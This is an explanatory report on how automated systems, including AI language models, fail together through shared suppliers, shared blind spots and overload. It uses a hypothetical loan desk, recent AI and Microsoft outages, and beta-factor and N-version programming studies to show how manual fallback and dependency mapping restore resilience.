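# Measuring fragility when automated systems fail together, and what manual fallback restores

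## What shared failures and manual fallback are

Organisations now use automated systems for much of their routine work, such as reading documents, scoring applications, flagging suspicious payments and answering customers. A survey cited in Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) found that around three quarters of UK financial services firms were using artificial intelligence by November 2024. All these systems fail occasionally, and organisations usually protect against this with a backup, either a second system or a group of people able to carry on the work.

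A backup protects only against failures it does not share with the main system. A second freezer saves the food if the first one's motor burns out, but not if the power goes out, because both freezers use the same supply.

Engineers call the loss of both freezers a common-cause failure, meaning that two or more systems fail from a shared cause. Under the ISO definitions in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, the failures also happen within a short time of each other, and none is a consequence of another. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, lists ordinary causes such as vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance. It also gives common-cause failure as one reason a classical reliability calculation can dangerously underestimate risk. Backups are prone to hidden common-cause problems because they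 mostly stand idle. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, helps to keep a database of common-cause failures at power plants, which includes components that have not failed yet but have a deficiency that would make them fail when needed.

Manual fallback is a way for people to keep a service going, at full or reduced volume, without the automated system. For example, a shop can take cash and write receipts by hand when its card terminal fails. Resilience is the ability to keep a service going, or restore it in time, when something fails. A bakery that loses one of its two ovens but still opens on time, with fewer loaves, is resilient. Fragility is harm that grows faster than the size of the disturbance. A passenger whose train is ten minutes late may lose only ten minutes, but if it is thirty minutes late, she may miss the last connection and be stranded overnight. A fragile service can look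 resilient for years if all its interruptions happen to be short.

A system can be good at its job without being resilient. Shelby argues that an accurate, fair and well-documented system can still leave a firm dependent on a single outside supplier, with no rehearsed way to carry on without it. A system can also fail without stopping. Shelby's example is a credit model whose applicants change gradually as the lender moves into a new customer segment. The model keeps scoring every application on time, but the scores get steadily worse. This is called silent degradation, and a monitor that checks only whether the system responds will miss it.

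### Three ways in which failures coincide

The simplest cause of shared failure is a shared component. Shelby describes a stylised firm in which one outside company supplies the language model behind a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads documents from new customers. Each use may be non-critical on its own, but an outage at the supplier affects all of them at once, and a firm that reviews its systems one at a time will miss this risk. Sharing is worse when a system and its safeguard depend on the same component. NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in the regulator's list of generic safety concerns, includes the use of the same sensors for control and for protection. A faulty sensor then sends the same wrong reading to the controls and to the equipment that should catch the error.

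Two systems that share no parts can also have a shared blind spot, meaning they fail on the same cases because they learned from similar data or their designers made the same assumption. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes common-cause failure in digital systems as a systematic fault triggered by a single event, and this description fits shared blind spots well. The fault can go unnoticed in every system that has it until an input triggers it.

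Researchers have measured how often large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Those models are now old, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that the newest, GPT-5.5 and its peers, still fail together.

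The overlap can defeat the common precaution of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. An organisation that has one model check another and treats agreement as confirmation should expect to accept some errors that both models make.

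Some pairs of models deviate together much more than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the deviations of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were almost unrelated across 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Yet Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to older models from the same two families and found that their errors correlated at 0.74. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that independence depends on both the pair of systems and the kind of work, so using different suppliers is not enough to establish it.

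Overload can make systems fail together even when they share no component or blind spot. When one system fails, its work moves to the next, which was sound until then but fails under the added load. In the same way, if one of two bridges into a town closes, the other jams. The NRC's list includes this domino effect alongside shared sensors, but under the ISO definition it is not a common-cause failure, because one failure is the consequence of the other. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Buying the second system from another maker may remove a shared component, but it does nothing about overload, which requires spare capacity or a way to turn work away. The mechanisms can also occur in sequence. For example, a supplier's outage can stop two systems at once, and the few people who take over the cases from both can then become overloaded.

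### People as the backup

The case for keeping people as a fallback is that they tend to fail for different reasons than automated systems do. A server outage does not stop a loan officer from reading a file, and a bad software update does not change what she knows about fraud. In *When Not to Automate*, a paper from Santander AI Lab, a research group at the Spanish bank, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) even call human roles a "non-correlated resilience layer", though they assert this without measuring it.

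Some measurements support a weaker claim. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models on 3,957 questions from tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe actions by software agents. The researchers chose question sets on which both made many mistakes. Unaided committees of three people got 62.5% right, and the model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. So a person was a more independent check on a model than a second model was, though their errors were still far from independent.

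Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were also positively correlated in forecasting. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Spiro suggests that the errors overlap because models learned human biases from their training text. His evidence is that models' errors closely match those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared, but the comparison covers only five categories of question, which is too few to establish much.

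A backup that makes different errors helps only if someone knows when to use it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it would have scored 78.0%. The methods they tested for choosing between the two answers fell far short of that. Across 260 combinations, even the best method in each averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever source was better on its own.

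People may also not be ready to take over. They are usually much slower than software, so a team that copes well with the difficult cases may be far too small to handle every case. They may also lack practice. Shelby counts human oversight as a resilience control only if the human path is staffed, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they exercise the path often enough. Where a firm has let the manual process decline, Shelby calls the fallback fictional, regardless of what the firm has written in its risk register. One of his examples shows how small cuts could lead to this. A firm keeps a contact centre as the fallback for its customer-service assistant, but as the assistant does well, the firm is increasingly tempted to cut the centre below the size the fallback needs.

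People may also rely on the same data as the software, so a reviewer who opens the same corrupted credit file will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. A reviewer who sees the software's suggestion first may also be swayed by it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that people working alone answered 36.7% correctly, while people who saw a shortlist of answers from the model, with reasons, answered 20.6% correctly. The comparison is observational, so the shortlist may not account for the whole difference, but the result is consistent with automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less than one should because it is usually right.

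The most important of these weaknesses depends on the kind of failure. In an outage, everybody knows the system has stopped, and the fallback depends on people's speed, practice and access to the files. In silent degradation, no alarm sounds, so people have to notice the wrong answers themselves. It then matters far more that they err on different cases from the system and check its work closely enough to spot its errors. An organisation may have a good fallback for outages and almost none for silent degradation.

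### The five signs and the loan desk

An assessor cannot wait for a service to fail in every possible way, so this report uses five signs of how well it would cope.

- Manual fallback: could people keep the service going, at full or reduced volume, without the automated system?
- Downtime tolerance is the longest interruption the service can bear before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- Novel-threat detection is the ability to notice an attack, fault or situation unlike those for which the makers built or trained the system.
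- The escalation rate is the share of cases that the automated system passes to a person.
- The last sign is the number of dependent systems, meaning automated systems that need the output of the work under assessment.

In July 2026 Rodríguez Arias and colleagues combined the five into a Resilience Reduction score (RR) between 0 and 1. The score is part of a protocol for deciding which roles an organisation should automate. The protocol also weighs savings, the loss of know-how, regulation and public trust, and recommends one of four options: automate the role, let AI do the work under human supervision, let AI assist a person who decides, or keep the role as it is.

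A hypothetical bank loan desk serves as the example for each step. Its downtime tolerance, escalation rate and number of dependent systems follow a worked example by Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, but the daily volumes were added to make calculations possible.

| The loan desk | Starting figure |
|---|---|
| Applications arriving | 400 a day |
| Escalation rate | 20%, or 80 applications a day |
| Cases the reviewers can handle | 100 a day |
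| Downtime tolerance | 24 hours |
| Dependent automated systems | 3 |

On an ordinary day, 80 cases reach reviewers who could handle 100. If the software stops, all 400 applications go to the same reviewers, who can decide only a quarter of them. These figures are not enough to judge two of the five signs. They don't show whether the desk has a manual fallback, because the reviewers may be unable to open an application without the failed software. They also don't show whether anyone at the desk would notice a new kind of fraud.

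The assessor first maps which automated systems depend on one another, because reviewing one system alone does not reveal a shared supplier. She then estimates how often the systems fail together. Next, she tests whether the desk notices new kinds of threat, checks the escalation rate, and compares the downtime tolerance with a measure of how fast the harm grows. She then has the reviewers take the work back in a trial, and checks them for complacency and for skill decay, the loss of ability to do a task unaided through lack of practice. She calculates the RR score after these tests because the quality of its inputs depends on them. The last step is to choose which work to keep manual and how to keep people ready to do it.

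## Mapping which automated systems depend on one another

A dependency map records what each automated system needs to work. An assessor draws one to find shared needs before an outage exposes them.

### Drawing the map

Shelby recommends starting from a service that customers would miss, such as deciding loan applications, and then listing every automated component that takes part in it. He wants the list to cover components the firm built, components inside products it bought, and models it uses over the internet. He warns that such lists often have gaps, because AI tends to arrive inside a vendor's product or through a team's change to its own workflow, and nobody adds it to the register. One way to find these gaps is to follow a few real cases from arrival to decision and check which software acted on them at each step.

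Shelby's mapping step stops at the AI components, but these also rest on ordinary infrastructure. For every component, the assessor therefore writes down:

- the model inside it, and the company that provides the model
- the supplier that sold the component to the firm
- the cloud, meaning the rented computers on which it runs, and where they are
- the data it reads, including the output of other components
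- the identity system, which checks who is logging in
- the network that connects it to the firm.

She then groups the components that share any of these entries. A component can belong to several groups, since it may share a cloud with one system and a data source with another.

The map should also include alarms and manual fallbacks, because people need them most when something else has failed. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reported that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme-park hotel, and that 15 guests suffered injuries. A hotel could easily miss this link if it listed its office software and its chlorine alarm separately.

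To illustrate the grouping, suppose the loan desk's software consists of three systems from three vendors. A document reader extracts income and spending from payslips and bank statements. A scorer decides the routine applications and escalates the rest. A summariser condenses each escalated case into a page for the reviewers. (These are separate from the three dependent systems that wait for the desk's decisions.) The assessor asks each vendor what its product runs on and enters the answers in a table.

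| | Document reader | Scorer | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A | B | C |
| Model provider | X | X | X |
| Cloud | First | Second | First |
| Data | Applicants' documents | Reader's output, credit records | Reader's output |
| Identity system | Bank's staff login | Bank's staff login | Bank's staff login |
| Network | Bank's internet line | Bank's internet line | Bank's internet line |

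The bank has three contracts with three vendors, but all three products depend on provider X. If X goes down, nothing reads or scores the applications, and all 400 a day go to the reviewers without summaries. The desk's figure of 100 cases a day may be based on reviewers having those summaries. If so, the desk would handle fewer than 100 cases a day during an outage of X, when the bank needs it as a fallback.

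Changing the model provider would not fix everything in the table. If the document reader gets an applicant's income wrong, the scorer and the summariser both receive the wrong figure, and a reviewer who trusts the summary will repeat the error. If the staff login fails, the reviewers may be unable to open any files.

The assessor should trace the three dependent systems in the same way. The RR score counts them, but that count doesn't show whether they would fail along with the desk. If the system that drafts loan contracts also uses X, reviewers could approve loans by hand and still have no contracts to send.

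For each shared supplier, she next asks what the service could do without it. Shelby calls a dependency substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could revert in time to a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual work or fixed rules, and irreducible if the firm has no workable fallback. A dependency can change class without the firm noticing. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a machine-learning model. If it then scraps the rules, it has no other way to monitor payments, and the dependency becomes irreducible. The loan desk's dependency on provider X is degradable only if the reviewers can open and decide applications without the failed software.

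Shelby also suggests putting a layer of software between a firm's applications and the model, so that the firm can change providers without rebuilding everything. But every application then depends on this layer, so it belongs on the dependency map too.

A finished map shows which systems could fail together. Measuring how often they do requires other tools, such as the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner.

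### Three AI providers on one morning

On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services had trouble within about an hour and a half of one another: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, which some reports call xAI. The timeline below, in Pacific time, combines ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

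| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | About 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | About 7:43 | 9:15 (ITPro) or 9:55 (Engadget) | A "routing error" until 8:17; no cause given for a second spell of errors |

The Claude and Grok outages were plausibly linked. ITPro reported that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Musk's company. After the September outage, SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners". But it did not name the partners, and Engadget noted that Anthropic had not said whether its own outage was related. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the lease alone does not prove that the Memphis failure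 caused Claude's outage.

The evidence that all three shared a cause is weaker. OpenAI attributed its first spell of errors to its own routing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. Xinhua wrote on 4 September that public information had not confirmed a shared cause.

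Some users on X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The only support for this is that ChatGPT failed last. ITPro cited no traffic figures, so the idea remains speculation.

That morning's failures matter most to firms whose backup is a second AI provider. A firm that relied on Claude and kept Grok in reserve could have had trouble with both for about two and three-quarter hours, even though rival companies run them. If its reserve was ChatGPT, the overlap could have lasted at least the 34 minutes of the routing error. Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates, not a complete stop, so some requests to Claude and ChatGPT probably got through. Engadget reported that Grok was down for three and a half hours.

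Such a firm should therefore ask where the backup's computers are, who owns them, and whether the backup would have enough capacity if many other customers switched to it at once. The users' theory about ChatGPT may be wrong, but such a rush is possible, and testing the backup when demand is low won't show whether it can handle one.

In ITPro's article, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, advised firms to use several models and to keep fallback workflows and continuity plans. On 3 September, using several models might not have been enough. Some services would have done best to wait. The loan desk can tolerate 24 hours of downtime, so it could have waited out a three-hour outage and then worked through the queue, without relying on a model it had hardly tested to make its decisions.

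### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

The second case is much better documented. On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, failed worldwide and disrupted parts of other Microsoft services. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to Microsoft's final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) reports that some UK hospitals rescheduled procedures and that Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email.

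According to the first official explanation, which the Hindustan Times relayed during the outage, something had made "otherwise perfectly fine servers" fail their automated health checks, which regularly test whether a server still responds. When a server fails a check, the system sends its traffic elsewhere. In this case, the other servers struggled under the extra load and failed their checks too.

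However, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the failure to a hidden defect in the gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to Exchange Online. Under heavy load, the defect made servers unresponsive, so the health checks correctly failed them. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reprints a statement in which Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, explains how the defect escaped notice. Microsoft had introduced it in a July software change, and it did no visible harm for more than three months. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker ones.

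Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Maintenance had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. (Lamanna had earlier blamed an unrelated issue from the day before.) North American traffic was at its daily peak. And Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online used. According to Microsoft's report, this combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

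The failure grew because each lost server left more traffic for the others to carry. If 14 servers in 100 are out of use, each of the remaining 86 carries about 16% more traffic than before. If 80 are out and the traffic keeps coming, each of the remaining 20 carries five times its normal share. According to Lamanna, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only.

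Microsoft had divided the gateway into partitions to contain such a failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracked the spread using traffic data from broadband providers. It dates the start to 17:35 UTC, over an hour later than Microsoft does. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes of 17:35.

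The outage combined two of the ways that failures coincide. The servers backed one another up but shared a component, the same faulty code, and overload then triggered the fault in one server after another. Extra servers running that code would at best have delayed the failure, and fixing the code did not end it alone, because the backlog of requests overloaded servers again as they came back. Infoblox measured connection attempts at up to 68% above the expected level, because email programs kept retrying, and responses at about 73% below it. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog keeps a system down after the original fault is gone.

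When mapping dependencies, the assessor should record where each system usually runs and where it goes when it fails over, and check what else will be running there. Microsoft, for example, runs two separate gateway systems so that services can move from one to the other when something breaks. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* (2026) recounts from the final report that, about 15 hours before the outage, a routing problem in the eastern United States delayed Teams, and its traffic moved automatically to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. The safeguard worked as intended, but it left two previously separate services sharing a gateway. A map of the normal arrangement would have been out of date by the time of the outage.

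Switching from the failing gateway to a second route helped Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recover early, but Exchange Online had no way to do the same. Some features that needed Exchange Online's data, such as calendars, therefore remained impaired even in services that had switched.

Microsoft plans to reduce sharing of the gateway. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, partitioned gateway capacity, and changes to how traffic, including Teams traffic, moves after a failure. Until these changes are in place and tested, a customer should treat the whole gateway as one entry on its dependency map.

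An outage of this length would have tested the loan desk far more than the one in September. If applicants emailed their documents through Exchange Online, the desk could have gone without new ones for 23 hours and 50 minutes, ten minutes short of its 24-hour downtime tolerance. The delayed messages would then have arrived in a rush. Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until almost 36 hours after it began.

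### What one firm cannot see

A bank can ask its vendors which model they use, but a vendor may not know where the model's provider rents its computers, or may decline to say. The answers can also go out of date. Shelby points out that the provider of an external model may change the version without notice.

It can even be hard to tell from outside which system has failed. During the Microsoft outage, complaints about Gmail on the reporting site Downdetector rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe thinks people probably blamed Gmail when their messages to Outlook users bounced back.

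No firm can see how many others depend on the same supplier. Provider X may be a tolerable risk for the loan desk alone, but if most lenders in the country use X, an outage could stop lending almost everywhere and leave customers with nowhere else to borrow. In Shelby's account, firms can each make a reasonable choice and together make the whole sector vulnerable. Only a body that collects information from many firms can detect that vulnerability.

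In the UK, part of that work falls to the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England group that watches for threats to the whole financial system. Shelby reports that in an April 2025 assessment of AI in finance, the committee identified reliance on a few outside providers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of risk to the whole system. The committee can identify this risk without knowing who depends on whom.

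The European Union comes closer to such a list. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Each register covers part of one firm's dependencies, and supervisors can compare registers to find suppliers that recur. DORA also provides for direct oversight of the most important suppliers. EU authorities had designated 19 suppliers for this oversight by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

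The UK equivalent is the regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*), bringing the total to nine.

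Under the regime, suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). These updates could give firms some of the information that was missing on 3 September. But the oversight covers only particular services to the financial sector, and hospitals or city governments that use the same supplier have no such regime.

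Designating a supplier for oversight does not guarantee that its services won't fail. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary had been under UK oversight for four months when Exchange Online went down. Four months is little time to change a supplier's engineering, and the designated services may not include email, so the outage is weak evidence of whether the regime will work in the long run.

AI companies are the more obvious gap, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine UK designations. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on most. The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

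Banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. The loan desk's assessor still has to press vendors A, B and C on whether they use provider X's computers, and get them to agree in their contracts to tell her if that changes. If a vendor will not answer, she should mark the entry as unknown and assume that its system depends on provider X until she learns otherwise.

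## Estimating how often systems fail together

The loan desk's map shows that its systems share a model provider, but the assessor also needs to estimate how often they will fail together, which could be every week or once in ten years. Suppose the bank adds a second scorer, from another vendor, to check the decisions of the first. Each scorer gets 1% of the desk's 400 daily applications wrong, or four a day. A wrong decision gets past the check only if both scorers are wrong about the same application, so the value of the second scorer depends on how often that happens.

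### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If the scorers err independently, an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. The chance that both are wrong is then 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. At 400 applications a day, that is one double error every 25 days on average.

The beta factor corrects this figure for shared causes. With a beta factor of 10%, a tenth of each scorer's errors, or 0.1% of applications, come from a cause that misleads both scorers. The remaining 0.9% are each scorer's own errors, and these still coincide by chance on 0.9% × 0.9% of applications. The total is:

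0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108%

This rate is about eleven times the independent figure and amounts to a double error every two or three days. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so if the bank added a third scorer with the same weakness, all three would still be wrong on about 0.1% of applications. Halving the beta factor to 5% would cut the rate for two scorers to about 0.059%.

Safety engineers estimate beta factors from checklists or from records of past failures. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist that engineers use to score a design on matters such as physical separation, diversity of equipment and staff training. They then convert the score into a beta factor. US nuclear analysts rely more on records, including the NRC's database of common-cause failures.

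Both methods leave a lot of uncertainty. A checklist score depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. Joint failures are rare, so records contain few of them. If 2 of 40 recorded failures also affected the partner, the best estimate of beta is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Analysts also have to decide which past failures could recur in the system they are assessing. Neither method was designed for language models, so the 10% used here is only an illustration.

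The beta factor for software faults is close to 100% when two systems run copies of the same program. In the UK air traffic failure of 2023, for example, the main system and its backup both stopped while processing the same flight plan. The beta factor is harder to estimate when different people write the two programs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and then choosing the output by vote. They called this N-version programming, and the reliability they expected from it depended on the programs failing independently.

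In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

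Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the approximately 126 expected from their separate failure rates if the versions failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed at once.

The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. The two versions in each pair came from different universities. In the table below, the failures are the researchers' counts, and the expected figure is the two failure rates multiplied together, then by a million.

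| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. But version 8 failed in only about a third of the cases where version 20 did. When two systems have different failure rates, an assessor therefore has to specify which system's failures the beta factor describes.

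Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The researchers did not blame the specification for these mistakes.

The result angered some supporters of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students argued that the programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were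 rare.

Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no sign that the six-program study had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

The strongest support for Knight's finding came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 simulated uses, which also found that failures were not independent. Its development method was close to the one UCLA recommended. The catalogue entry for the paper on the experiment, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, lists both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, as authors, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as the work of one side.

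Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. A single version failed on average in about 700 cases per million, while a majority vote of three versions failed in about 40 per million. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed in only about one case per million. The bank's second scorer could likewise be well worth having even if it catches far fewer errors than the simple multiplication suggests.

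### Why separate work leads to the same errors

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if their developers never communicate and the programs share no components.

Their model starts with everyone who might have written the program. For each input, let θ be the share of these people whose version would fail on it. If a project picks two authors at random, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives:

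chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term multiplies the versions' failure probabilities, as if they failed independently. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic job it is above zero, so versions picked this way will on average fail together more often than independence would predict.

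Suppose 384 of the loan desk's 400 daily applications are routine and 16 are hard, perhaps because the applicants have several irregular sources of income. Suppose also that the two scorers err independently within each class.

| | Routine | Hard | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| Each scorer is wrong on | 0.5% | 13% | 1% |
| Both scorers are wrong on | 0.0025% | 1.69% | 0.07% |

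Each scorer is still wrong on 1% of applications overall, but both are wrong on 0.07%, seven times the rate expected if their errors were independent. About 97% of the double errors come from the 16 hard applications. Changing the model provider might not help, because these errors come from the applications. Sending the hard applications straight to reviewers would remove nearly all the double errors, as long as the desk can identify those applications.

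The overlap also depends on the mix of cases. If the bank starts advertising to freelancers and the share of hard cases doubles to 8%, each scorer's error rate rises by half, to about 1.5%, but the rate at which both err nearly doubles, to 0.14%. A beta factor measured before the campaign would be out of date. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation figure could capture how joint failures vary between inputs, and the beta factor has the same limitation.

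Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single version fails twice in 10,000 uses. To get the failure rate below one in a billion, a project would need 5 voting versions if failures were independent, but 17 under their model. On inputs where more than half of all versions fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

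The formula describes the average pair, so a particular pair can fail together less often than it predicts. Versions 3 and 24 in the 1986 experiment never failed together. An organisation could look for such a pair, but it would have to measure how often the versions fail together, because developing them separately doesn't guarantee that they won't.

### How often AI models are wrong together

The rate at which models agree on wrong answers means little without the rate expected by chance. Kim and colleagues' finding that models choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time came from questions with four options, where that is less than twice the chance rate. They also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong on these questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, more than three times the 12.7% expected from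 random choice.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, overlapped more in their errors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An assessor who found such a match would have good reason to ask both vendors whether they sell the same underlying model. Comparing errors can thus reveal shared components missing from the dependency map.

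To see how the overlap could affect a whole market, the researchers simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the difference is legitimate, because accurate models should agree on who is unsuitable. But the simulation suggests how a borrower whom one lender's model wrongly rejects could be rejected by other lenders too.

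Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by luck alone, so high agreement between good models is unremarkable. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, their score is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a choice given a low probability counts for less than one given a high probability.

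The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, a pattern that Kim and colleagues also found. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty explained little of the trend.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had 12 models write solutions to 224 problems and checked which tests each solution failed. Solutions from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the others. These studies used different tasks and measures, so it remains unclear whether better models are generally more likely to share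 failures with other models.

Double errors can become rarer as models grow more capable, even if their errors overlap more. For example, two models might each go from 4% wrong to 1% wrong while the share of one's errors that the other repeats rises from 20% to 40%. The rate of double errors would then fall from 0.8% to 0.4%. An assessor should judge the backup by the rate of double errors.

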